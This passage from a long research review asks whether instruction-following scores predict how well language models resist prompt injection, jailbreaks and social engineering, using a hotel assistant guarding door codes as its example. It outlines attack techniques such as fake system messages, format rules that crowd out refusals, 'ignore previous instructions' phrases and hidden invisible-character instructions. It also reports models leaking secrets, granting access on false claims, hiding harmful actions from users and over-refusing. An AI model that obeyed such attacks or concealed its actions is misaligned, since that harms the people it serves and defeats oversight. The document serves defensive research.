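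The attacking model has no safety restrictions and targets the current version of the model in training, so the attacks get harder as that model improves. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and training reinforces the answers that pass. The team also mixed in a few ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve the model's other abilities.

#### Results for GPT-5-Mini

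The table compares GPT-5-Mini with GPT-5-Mini-R, the version trained on IH-Challenge. The figures are percentages, except the preference score, which is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks in which the rule held against adaptive human attackers | 63.8 | 88.2 |
| Average of 16 robustness tests | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6 | 0.7 |
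| System IFEval | 92 | 96 |
| TensorTrust, user against system prompt | 86 | 94 |
| Maths tutor keeps the answer secret, user against system prompt | 96 | 99 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44 | 100 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86 | 86 |
| Harmless requests handled correctly, IH-Challenge | 79 | 100 |
| Harmless requests handled correctly, TensorTrust | 91 | 90 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71 | 66 |
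| User preference score | 46 | 40 |

The first row comes from 127 remote workers who could refine their attacks after each failure. Each worker attacked ten combinations of a task type and a version of the model. Those who succeeded against a combination shared a bounty, usually $510. The trained model resisted more often than the original, even though workers made more attempts per task against it (52 on average, compared with 33). When the same model also had to approve each answer in a second check, the attackers succeeded in 7.1% of tasks, down from 11.7%.

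The last two rows show a small drop in chat quality. OpenAI lists them under "No capability regressions" in its announcement, while the paper calls them slight regressions. Scores on science and maths questions hardly changed.

#### What happened when the team left tasks out

Guo and colleagues also trained versions of the model without some groups of tasks. The figures are averages over several tests, in percent, with higher scores better throughout:

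| Training tasks | Robustness | Harmless requests handled correctly | Safety | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four groups | 94.1 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 77.3 |
| Without anti-over-refusal | 95.7 | 83.1 | 97.4 | 61.3 |
| Combined and input-conditioned only | 92.4 | 89.9 | 95.7 | 75.1 |

Without the anti-over-refusal tasks, the model looks more robust and safer, but its helpfulness is 16 points lower.

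The last two rows differ only in whether training included the single-rule tasks, which are the most like IFEval. Adding them raised robustness by 3.3 points but lowered helpfulness by 13.8. Without tasks that penalize refusal, training on single rules under attack apparently taught the model to refuse too much.

No version of the model was trained without the attacker or without conflicts, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from practising the rules themselves.

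### What the GPT-5-Mini result supports

GPT-5-Mini also improved on some tasks quite unlike those it was trained on, which strengthens the case that the skill carries over. In one, a maths tutor may give hints but not the answer, a rule that a script cannot grade reliably. Another planted instructions in a tool's output, which none of the training tasks did.

The human attackers targeted the same 19 types of rule that the model had practised, so its improvement against them is less surprising. At least six of those types protect something, such as a PIN, a password or the system prompt. The hotel's ban on giving out access codes resembles these, so the model's gains on such rules could have come from training on similar ones rather than from practice with JSON.

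The attacks also differed from the caller's. In one of the team's attack sets, the user inserts fake system messages that claim a higher priority than the real ones. This is false authority, but in a form that would work only on a machine. The team reports gains against these attacks, but gives no separate results for urgency, sympathy or trust built up over several messages.

The training has limits even on the tasks it used. When Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker against a fixed GPT-5-Mini-R, the attack success rate gradually climbed. In addition, all the evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of one of its own models.

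The result is weak evidence that the format score predicts resistance to social engineering. GPT-5-Mini had a format score of 92% on System IFEval before training, yet human attackers got it to break its rules in more than a third of the tasks. Training raised the format score by 4 points and resistance to human attackers by 24. The two scores rose together, but because the model practiced under attack, this shows only that such practice improved rule-following when no one is attacking. To support the argument, the result would have to show that a model good at following rules when no one is attacking will also follow them under attack.

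### Replications on open models

Zheng and colleagues, who built the VerIH dataset, come closest to testing the effect of practice without pressure from an attacker. They took 7,192 tasks with IFEval-style rules in the system prompt and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with the rules. In one example, the system prompt asks for at least eight highlighted passages, and the rewritten message asks for a meal plan without special formatting. The training tasks include no adaptive attacker, and none concern safety.

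They also trained versions of four of the models on the same number of tasks, but with no conflicts. The table compares both trained versions with the original models. The conflict score comes from IHEval, a test of conflicting instructions from different sources. The jailbreak columns give the attack success rate, so lower is better. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Conflict score, before | After calm training | After conflict training | Jailbreaks, before | After calm training | After conflict training |
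| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.3 | 42.4 | 57.2 | 73.3 | 61.5 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 54.0 | 63.5 | 64.1 | 58.0 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.8 | 53.0 | 66.0 | 49.6 | 41.1 | 31.8 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.0 | 22.1 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 94.5 | 71.1 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that training on conflicts is essential. It clearly works better, but training without conflicts also helped. It raised the conflict score by about 6 points on average and lowered the jailbreak success rate by 5 points, compared with 19 points on both measures for training that included conflicts. The benefit is not reliable, because training without conflicts made Phi easier to jailbreak. Over-refusal does not explain the improvement in the Qwen models, which still answered at least 98% of harmless requests.

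This is the best evidence that training a model to follow simple rules, without any attacks, makes it more resistant to them, but the training differed somewhat from IFEval. The rules were in the system prompt, and every model was also told during training to think about how the system prompt relates to the user's message and to prioritize the system prompt. Part of the gain may come from practising that instruction.

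Another of the team's experiments suggests that the instruction matters a lot. They trained Qwen3-8B on the dataset with conflicts, once with the instruction and once without it:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | IFEval | TensorTrust attacks that worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.1 | 49.1 |
| With the instruction | 87.4 | 32.6 |
| Without the instruction | 91.9 | 52.7 |

The higher a version's format score, the easier it was to attack, so anyone choosing among the three by IFEval would have picked the worst one for guarding an access code.

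Training on simple conflicts can also help a model handle other conflicts, even if it never practises a rule that a hotel would use. *Goal-Goal Conflicts* trained two small models on 9,544 pairs of conflicting text-processing instructions, like the tags and swapped letters described above. It then tested them on four benchmarks of conflicting instructions, which included protecting secrets and ignoring commands planted in tool outputs. Average performance under conflict, as a percentage of performance without it, rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B. Performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points on average.

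The training had no attacker, so a model apparently doesn't need to train against one to improve on fixed tests. But neither the team nor Zheng and colleagues tested attacks that adapt to the trained models. In the part of OpenAI's experiment that most resembles the hotel's caller, a person keeps changing their approach until something works. Nobody has yet repeated that part on open models.

Zheng and colleagues also report a failure by their trained Qwen3-8B that is similar to the hotel's case. The system prompt told the model to grant access only if the user entered the correct password. The user claimed to have done so without entering any password, and the model granted access. In its reasoning, the model accepted the claim as confirmation and wrongly stated that the system prompt did not mention checking passwords.

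## The argument that obedience is itself the weakness

A high format score could also be a bad sign. The models that score best may be the ones that the hotel's caller can manipulate most easily, for three reasons:

1. Format tests reward a model for doing what the text in front of it asks.
2. Manipulation is text that asks for something.
3. Nothing in a format test rewards a model for checking who is asking.

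A developer who trains a model for a higher score might therefore make it more obedient to everyone, including the caller. *Silent Egress* (2026), which studies AI agents that leak data after reading planted web content, predicts that a model that followed instructions perfectly would carry out injected instructions exactly as written. The paper's experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, so they did not test this prediction about better models.

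The limit case also has a gap, because the hotel's ban on giving out codes is an instruction too. The model cannot obey both the ban and the caller, so "following instructions perfectly" does not determine what it should do. Its obedience helps the caller only if it puts his instructions above the hotel's.

### How far the premises hold

Format tests do mostly reward doing what the text asks, since a model passes by following every rule in the prompt.

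The claim that manipulation is text that asks for something fits a planted command better than it fits the caller, who sets up a false situation before he asks for anything improper. If obedience alone explained his success, the story around the request would make no difference. But *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that the success of planted instructions varied with the persuasion principle behind them, and that appeals to what other people do, or to consistency, worked most widely across models.

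Format tests don't reward a model for checking who is asking, because they contain no conflict between sources. But training that raises a model's format score doesn't necessarily make it worse at checking. For example, preference optimisation made Llama 3.1 8B better at format but easier to hijack, while OpenAI's training on IH-Challenge improved both format and resistance to hijacking.

Zhao and colleagues propose "Obedience Bias" as the cause. In their view, training a model to be helpful, using human ratings of its answers, also makes it susceptible to orders from people who claim a high rank. In their tests, a claim of executive permission led agents to skip two-factor authentication or export sensitive data without encryption. The team regards the large drop in compliance under authority as confirmation. The drop does show that the models are susceptible to claimed rank, but it doesn't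 show that this kind of training is the cause, because the team did not compare models with and without it.

### Questions hidden in search results

*Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* is an early test of the argument. Li, Peng and colleagues gave eight models from 2023 a question and a passage of search results that contained the answer. They then added a second, harmless question to the end of the passage, which the same passage also answered. The system prompt told the model to ignore any instructions in the search results, so a model that answered the second question broke a rule. The team used 1,000 cases from each of four public question-answering datasets.

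They computed two measures. Let Acc be the model's accuracy on the user's question without an injection, Adv its accuracy on the same question with one, and Adv′ its accuracy on the injected question. Then:

performance drop rate = (Acc − Adv) / Acc

instruction discrimination rate = Adv / (Adv + Adv′)

Suppose a model normally answers 80 of 100 users correctly. With injections, it correctly answers 60 of the users' questions and 20 of the injected ones. Its performance drop rate is (80 − 60)/80 = 25%, and its discrimination rate is 60/(60 + 20) = 75%. Suppose a second model also starts at 80 but refuses almost everything once an injection is present, correctly answering 8 users' questions and no injected ones. Its discrimination rate is 100%, but its performance drop rate is 90%. Either measure alone could mislead the hotel, which can detect the over-refusal by using both.

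Li and colleagues chose the models from AlpacaEval, which ranks models by how often a language model judges their answers to general requests to be better than a reference model's. The table compares these win rates with the models' resistance to the injected questions. The paper gives exact resistance scores only in charts, so the last column uses the groups described in the paper's text.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Resistance to injected questions |
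| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 92.7 | Among the three weakest |
| Claude-2 | 91.4 | Among the three strongest |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | 90.6 | Weakest |
| Vicuna-33B | 89.0 | Among the three strongest |
| Vicuna-13B | 82.1 | Middle |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 81.1 | Middle |
| Alpaca-7B | 26.5 | Among the three weakest |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | not listed | Among the three strongest |

Zephyr scored far higher on AlpacaEval than the other 7-billion-parameter model and beat several larger ones, yet it was the worst of all the models at resisting injected questions. The team suspects that some models have had so much instruction tuning that they follow any phrase that looks like an instruction.

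The table as a whole doesn't support the claim that better instruction-followers are easier targets. Alpaca has by far the lowest win rate and is also among the weakest under injection, while Claude-2 does well on both. The results fit the team's more modest conclusion that following instructions well and resisting injection need not go together.

Injected questions did the most damage at the end of the passage, and the weaker models were especially sensitive to their position. Models generally resisted the attack better when the user's question came after the passage, although GPT-3.5-Turbo was an exception. Some of the apparent obedience may therefore be a tendency to respond to whatever came last.

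Another experiment seems to favour the obedience argument more directly. When the researchers added a phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, the three strongest models lost the most accuracy and the three weakest hardly changed. Li and colleagues infer that models with a better grasp of the prompt can be easier to compromise with such phrases. A more mundane explanation is that the weakest models had already lost much of their accuracy to the plain injection, so they had less left to lose.

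AlpacaEval also doesn't test format, and its scores can move in the opposite direction to IFEval's, as they did for the Tülu model. The study does show that a good general reputation for following instructions did not protect a model from obeying instructions in the wrong place.

### Better summaries and more hijacking

In a small study from December 2025, *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae report the pattern we would expect if obedience is itself the weakness. They tested JATMO, a defence that takes a model that has had no instruction tuning and trains it on a single task. Because the model never learns to follow instructions in general, it should treat an injected instruction as more text to process.

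The task here was to summarise three reviews of beauty products. The researchers trained three small models in this way on 1,500 examples and, for comparison, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already had instruction tuning, on the same examples. They then hid instructions among the reviews, telling the model either to add a certain word to its summary or to give the date. Each model faced 72 attacks of each type. ROUGE-L measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, from 0 to 1.

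| Model | ROUGE-L | Attacks that worked (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.29 | 9.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.33 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 4B | 0.43 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 | 100.0 |

The two columns rank the models in the same order, and Suri and McCrae conclude that models better at following instructions are also better at following malicious ones. But with four models, unrelated scores would match in this way by chance one time in 24. GPT-3.5 also wrote the reference summaries, so a measure of shared wording favours GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also the only instruction-tuned model in the table. Without it, three models remain, and the probability of a chance match rises to one in six. The order of the bottom two models depends on a difference of two successful attacks, since 14 of 144 worked on the smaller Qwen model and 16 on LLaMA.

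The comparison between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other models is still informative. A model that has never learned to follow instructions is hard to redirect, but it would be no use to the hotel because it couldn't follow the ban on giving out codes either.

A model can also resist an instruction because it lacks the skill to carry it out. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) planted instructions in passages that models had to answer questions about. Qwen3-1.7B kept to its task mainly because it could not do what the planted instruction demanded. When the instruction demanded an exact phrase, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B complied at least 99.4% of the time. Lack of skill can therefore cause both a low format score and a low attack success rate in weak models. It is unlikely to protect the hotel, because a model needs almost no skill to copy a door code from a booking record.

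### Competing objectives in training

Another version of the argument comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed that safety training fails partly because of competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict.

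In one type of attack, the user adds harmless-looking rules about the form of the answer that together leave no room for a refusal. The model has learned to follow such rules, so it begins an answer that complies. Once it has begun, its training to continue text plausibly makes it less likely to switch to a refusal. A model good at format constraints might be especially vulnerable, because the attack relies on the model following the user's rules.

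The team tested the idea on 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 answered one (3%) in plain form and eight (25%) with the restrictive rules added. As a control, the team reversed the rules to encourage refusals, and GPT-4 answered none. For Claude v1.3, the figures were 0%, 16% and 0%. The control results suggest that the content of the rules caused the change, and not just the longer prompt.

The same thing could happen in the hotel without any mention of danger. If a guest asks for his complete booking record as a JSON object with every field filled in, the request pushes the assistant towards including the access code, and the push is stronger the more reliably the assistant completes JSON objects. But a reliable assistant should also be better at obeying the hotel's ban. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger, because Wei and colleagues did not compare models by their format scores.

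In their results, GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to one kind of attack and less vulnerable to another. GPT-4 could read requests in an encoded form that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand, and it sometimes answered them, so its greater ability created a new weakness. But one popular role-play attack worked on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the team's attacks worked on each of the three models.

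Wei and colleagues describe a second cause of failure, mismatched generalisation, which has little to do with obedience. A model learns its general abilities from far more varied text than its safety training covers, so it may receive a harmful request in a form it never learned to refuse. Researchers still use both explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) repeats them and tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model can resist separately.

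### A model that follows every rule and can still be misled

The obedience argument requires only that a model can follow rules perfectly in ordinary conditions and still be weak under attack, not that every good rule-follower is weak. A mathematical proof shows that this is possible for a very simple kind of model. In *Logicbreaks*, Xue, Khare and colleagues (2025) studied rules of the form "if P and Q, then R" in small transformers. Transformers are the type of neural network behind current language models, and their attention mechanism determines how much each part of the input influences the next step.

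Suppose the hotel's rule is "if the user asks for a code, refuse", and the known fact is that the user has asked for a code. Write the state as two numbers, one for "asked" and one for "refuse", where 1 means true. The state starts at (1, 0). The rule's condition holds, so the model adds the rule's conclusion, (0, 1), and the new state is (1, 1). The assistant refuses. In general, apart from a small error term, the model computes:

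next state = current state + the sum of the conclusions of all rules whose conditions hold

It then sets every entry to 0 or 1. The first theorem is that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can carry out this reasoning correctly for any set of such rules and facts, as long as the number of rules plus the number of steps stays below a limit.

Their second theorem shows how to mislead the same model. The attacker appends a row to the input that acts as a rule with the same condition as the hotel's rule and the opposite conclusion, (0, −1). The two conclusions cancel, so the entry for "refuse" stays at 0 and the hotel's rule has no effect. Similar rows can delete a known fact or force the model into a state the attacker chooses. The model can't reject the row because it processes the attacker's additions the same way as the hotel's rules.

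The result depends on several assumptions:

- The attack theorem covers the particular transformer that the team constructed, not every transformer that can follow the rules.
- The rules are simple if-then statements. The theory does not cover rules that say "for all" or "there exists".
- The rules are in the prompt. Rules that a model learned in safety training are outside the theory.
- The attacker can append any numbers, including negative ones, directly to the model's internal representation of the input. A real attacker can only choose words.

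Xue and colleagues then tested the theory on trained models. In small transformers that learned the rules from data, the attacks that deleted a fact or suppressed a rule worked with minor changes, but the one meant to force a chosen state did not. They also trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on crafting recipes from the video game *Minecraft* and used a program to search for attack text. The text it found suppressed a chosen recipe exactly as intended in 11% to 29% of cases. Using 15 handwritten prompts with Llama-3-8B, they found that adding a sentence telling the model to forget its instructions reduced attention to the relevant rule in many layers.

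The team calls the link between the theory and large models "only correlational". The theorem also doesn't compare models, so it gives no reason to expect that a model with a higher format score is easier to mislead. It does show that, for these small models, a perfect score without an attacker doesn't guarantee resistance when there is one.

### Separating obedience from source discrimination

The main reply to the obedience argument is that a model can be good at carrying out instructions and also good at telling which ones have authority. A simple formula shows what follows if these are separate abilities:

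breach rate = c × m

Here c is the chance that the model carries out an instruction that it treats as legitimate, and m is the chance that it treats a manipulative instruction as legitimate. A format test gives an estimate of c, and m measures failures of source discrimination. The numbers for these three models are invented:

| Model | c | m | Breach rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 24% |
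| B | 0.95 | 0.30 | 28.5% |
| C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.75% |

B and C have the same format score, which is higher than A's. B is easier to manipulate than A, but C is much harder, and the caller succeeds six times as often with B as with C. The hotel would therefore draw opposite conclusions about the format score from comparing A with B and A with C.

A higher format score can therefore go with more or fewer breaches, depending on how m varies with c. Going from A's compliance to B's raises c by about 19%, so to keep the breach rate at 24%, m would have to fall from 0.30 to 0.24/0.95, or about 0.253. Format scores predict resistance if better format-followers usually have an m below that value, and weakness if their m is usually above it.

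The formula also shows that obedience alone can explain little of the difference in breach rates between leading models, whose IFEval scores are a few points apart. With m fixed at 0.30, raising c from 0.91 to 0.95 raises the breach rate only from 27.3% to 28.5%. Differences in m can be far larger. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tested an attack that succeeded in 97% of trials with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 96% with GPT-4.1 mini, 68% with GPT-4o mini and 0% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The model only had to write a marker word, which presumably all four could do, so a difference in the ability to carry out the instruction can hardly explain the gap.

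#### When obedience also protects the secret

The formula is unfair to the carry-over argument in one respect. It assumes that a model never leaks a code when it correctly treats the caller's request as illegitimate. But a model can recognise the conflict and leak anyway, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes did in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*. If e is the chance of such a lapse, then:

breach rate = c × m + e × (1 − m)

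A model that follows rules more reliably should have fewer lapses. In an extreme case, the assistant forgets the ban as often as it breaks any other rule and leaks the code each time, so e = 1 − c. The breach rates for A, B and C are then 38%, 32% and 9.5%. B is now safer than A, as it would be for any shared value of m below one half. If only one broken rule in ten would leak a code, e is a tenth as large, and B is again the easier target, at about 29% against 25% for A.

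The same formula can therefore represent both arguments, with different inputs. If the carry-over argument is right, most breaches should be lapses, whereas if the obedience argument is right, most should happen because the model accepts the caller's authority. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* found both kinds, in different models.

### What changes the chance of being fooled

How m varies with c is a question for experiments, and the answer can depend on how the developer writes the prompt. *BASIS* (2026) tested six open models on tasks such as translation and summarising, with instructions planted in the text. It estimated each model's robustness from its attention patterns, as one minus the average predicted chance that the model would obey the planted instruction. Across 144 combinations of model, task and prompt, this estimate had a rank correlation of −0.99 with the actual attack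 success rate. These are the results for the three Qwen3 models, where higher is better:

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt with explicit boundaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.21 | 0.84 |

The largest model is the easiest to redirect with the plain prompt, but the hardest with a prompt that repeats the task and adds an explicit safety rule. The paper suggests that larger models follow whatever instructions they find when the prompt is vague, and that the same ability helps them respect clear boundaries. Model size is not the same as a score on a format-following test, and Gemma2-2B did not fit the pattern, since it was fairly robust even with the plain prompt. Still, the formula allows this kind of reversal, so the hotel could change which of two models is safer by rewriting its system prompt.

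*BASIS* also found that models can obey a planted instruction even when their attention patterns reveal it. In all six models, a simple classifier could use these patterns to tell without error whether the text contained a planted instruction, including when the model went on to obey it. Predicting whether the model would obey required a different and much larger set of attention heads, the units that direct attention within each layer.

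A very capable model can also have a high m. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues found in *INFUSE* (2026) that GPT-5 often carries out injected instructions as if its task required them.

A single model can also have different values of m for different types of attack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in documents that models used to prepare compliance paperwork. Claude Sonnet 5 gave in to each of four types of attack between 0% and 5% of the time, but it gave in to attempts to falsify the content 45% of the time. Its average of 10.7% is not close to its rate for any of the five types.

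The same wording can have opposite effects on two models from one developer. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) hid instructions in invisible characters and sometimes added a phrase telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. The phrase reduced compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% in Claude Opus but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% in Claude Sonnet. *Reverse CAPTCHA* suggests that Opus was trained to resist such language, while the commanding tone may make Sonnet more likely to follow instructions. If so, the obedience argument describes Sonnet better than Opus.

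In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, injections that worked on GPT-5, the most robust model tested, also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average. Those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 carried over only 39.1% of the time. Attacks that break a strong model thus tend to break weaker ones, which suggests that models differ partly in a general level of resistance. A format score could predict that level only if developers who train models to follow rules well also tend to train them to check where a rule comes from.

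## What comparisons across model families show

A limited search found no study that correlates scores on IFEval or similar tests with resistance to social engineering, prompt injection or jailbreaks across model families. The closest evidence comes from Mu, Lu and colleagues, who tested seven models on System IFEval and TensorTrust. The two sets of scores have a rank correlation of 0.50.

Two other teams collected some of the relevant data. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gathered IFEval scores for the models they tried to jailbreak, but their main analysis compares resistance with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU. *TamperBench* (2026) includes both IFEval and jailbreak tests, and found that changes in capability and changes in safety were largely independent. But it measured how models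 change when someone fine-tunes or tampers with them, so the result is more relevant to skill transfer than to choosing between models.

Most comparisons across families relate resistance to general capability rather than to format scores, so their evidence about format scores is useful but indirect. Among weaker models, format scores tend to rise with general capability, as they did for the five models that Zheng and colleagues tested. If capability strongly predicted resistance, a format score would predict it too, as a proxy for capability. If capability is a poor predictor, a format score could predict resistance well only by measuring something about it that knowledge tests miss.

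### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models using only prompt injections. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email in the inbox and wants the assistant to mark an important message about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attacker can see the whole conversation up to that point and knows exactly which action the assistant has to take. In most scenarios, the attack counts as a success only if the assistant takes the harmful action and its final message to the user shows no sign of it. A program checks the action, and a language model grades the message.

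No model resisted every attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Claude in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results and against Gemini in all 37.

These attack success rates had a correlation of −0.31 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack. The p-value was 0.3, which means unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time. Even if the correlation is real, capability would account for only about a tenth of the variation in success rates (0.31 squared). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks worked on Gemini 8.5% of the time and on Kimi 4.8% of the time.

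Capability tracked resistance more closely within the Claude family. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. With only three models, this is weak evidence. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability.

The competition is strong evidence that people can break all of these models, but it differs from the hotel's case. Attackers could revise a planted text and try again, but unlike the hotel's caller, they could not continue the conversation after the agent replied. The team describes two of the three most successful strategies as classic social engineering. One was to tell the agent to stop thinking critically, and the other was to offer it rewards or threaten it with punishment. Both are cruder than the caller's story about a guest in the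 rain.

The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, about twice its official rate. About half of those attempts were scored as failed attacks because the model's final message revealed too much. A hotel would count all of the harmful actions as security failures, since a burglar can use an access code whether or not the assistant admits to sharing it.

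The models were also not all tested under the same conditions. The organisers turned off step-by-step reasoning for most models but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Three models could not process images, so they skipped the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer screen. Attacks on Gemini succeeded most often in those scenarios, at 16.2%. Participants also chose which models to attack, but most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the team found no clear relation between the number of attackers and the attack success rate.

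To compare the models on identical attacks, the team replayed 2,679 of the successful ones against all 13 models and two added ones. The ranking stayed broadly similar, with 2.5% of the attacks working on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus. *It's a TRAP!* found the same lopsided pattern with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, so models do seem to differ in their general level of resistance, which GPQA scores don't measure well.

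### Nineteen models on the same tasks

Nguyen and colleagues found GPT-5 carrying out planted instructions as if its task required them in INFUSE, a benchmark that uses a fixed set of 56 attacks instead of human attackers. Each of 19 models worked as an agent on up to 40 computing tasks, such as fixing a bug or organising files, by typing commands in an isolated environment. The team hid one of the attacks in something the agent was likely to read, such as a file, a settings page or a program's output. The attacks were designed to make the agent cause harm, for example by sending passwords to a stranger or giving an account more access than it should have. GPT-4o mini then read the log and judged whether the agent had acted on the planted instruction.

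Over 26,220 attacked runs with no added defence, the attack success rate averaged 19.6% across models. The correlation between models' attack success rates and their MMLU-Pro scores was −0.28, close to the competition's −0.31. The MMLU-Pro comparison covers 16 of the models and leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which are among the most capable.

The table shows 11 of the 19 models, in percent:

| Model | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
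| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 41.9 | 92.5 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8 | 77.5 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9 | 17.5 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.3 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7 | 67.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.9 | 72.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 92.5 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 | 65.0 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4 | 75.0 | 52.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2 | 62.5 | 42.5 |

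Three models each completed 92.5% of the tasks when not under attack, but attacks on them succeeded 12.6%, 26.3% and 41.9% of the time. Across the 18 models with a result for unattacked tasks, the rank correlation between completion rate and attack success rate was about 0.11. Task completion without attacks was therefore a very poor predictor of which models an attacker could redirect.

Model size predicted resistance no better. The larger model was harder to attack in the Llama and Gemma families, but within Qwen the smallest model had the lowest attack success rate and the largest had the highest. The smallest Qwen model is from a newer generation, so newer training may explain its result. OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano was much harder to redirect than the full GPT-5. GPT-5 completed 94.3% of its tasks under attack, so its user would have seen finished work and might not have suspected an attack.

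Nguyen and colleagues warn against concluding from Claude Sonnet 4.6's 3.2% rate that it is the safest model. Sonnet often reached the spending limit for a run before finishing, which gave it less chance to obey a planted instruction. On a second measure, based on concrete traces of an attack such as an altered file, Sonnet's rate was 11.4%, and six of the other models did better.

The judge, GPT-4o mini, also missed 40% of the cases that people labelled as compliance in a sample of runs. But judges from three developers ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.9, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

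INFUSE is less relevant to the hotel's question than the competition in one respect, because its attacks don't adapt to what the model does. It also has no equivalent of the caller, since the user is honest and the danger comes from the files.

### When capability does predict resistance

Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger relationship. They had language models attack other models and measured how the result depended on the difference in capability between attacker and target. They tested more than 600 pairs, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to OpenAI's o3.

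The attacker used four jailbreak methods to try to get the target to help with one of 50 harmful requests. One method relies on persuasion techniques, and another, Crescendo, builds up over several messages. Both resemble the caller's approach more than a command hidden in a file does, but the aim was to get dangerous content rather than a secret the target had been told to keep. Safety training would normally make the attackers refuse, so the team first removed it by training them on about 1,500 harmful examples. For each attacker-target pair, the team recorded the success rate of the best method, allowing up to 25 attempts per request.

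To measure the gap between two models, they convert each MMLU-Pro score, p, to a scale without upper or lower limits:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

They then fit a straight line between this gap and the logit of the attack success rate. For the typical target, the line is:

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If the attacker and target both score 60% on MMLU-Pro, the gap is 0 and the predicted attack success rate is about 31%. If the target scores 80% and the attacker 60%, the gap is about −0.98 and the prediction drops to 8%. If the attacker scores 80% and the target 60%, the prediction rises to 71%. So if somebody releases a better attacker, the hotel's assistant could become easier to break even though it hasn't changed.

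Capability explained most of the differences between targets. The fitted curve accounted for 83% of the variation in the highest success rate that any attacker achieved against each target (R² = 0.83).

That figure leaves out the three sizes of Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 8B, which were all far harder to jailbreak than their MMLU-Pro scores would suggest. The team suspects Meta's safety training is the reason, because Llama 2 is known for refusing harmless requests and Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained to resist attacks. Later Llama models fit the general trend. The exceptions matter to the hotel because they show that a developer's choices can outweigh capability in determining resistance. The team advises caution when comparing different families.

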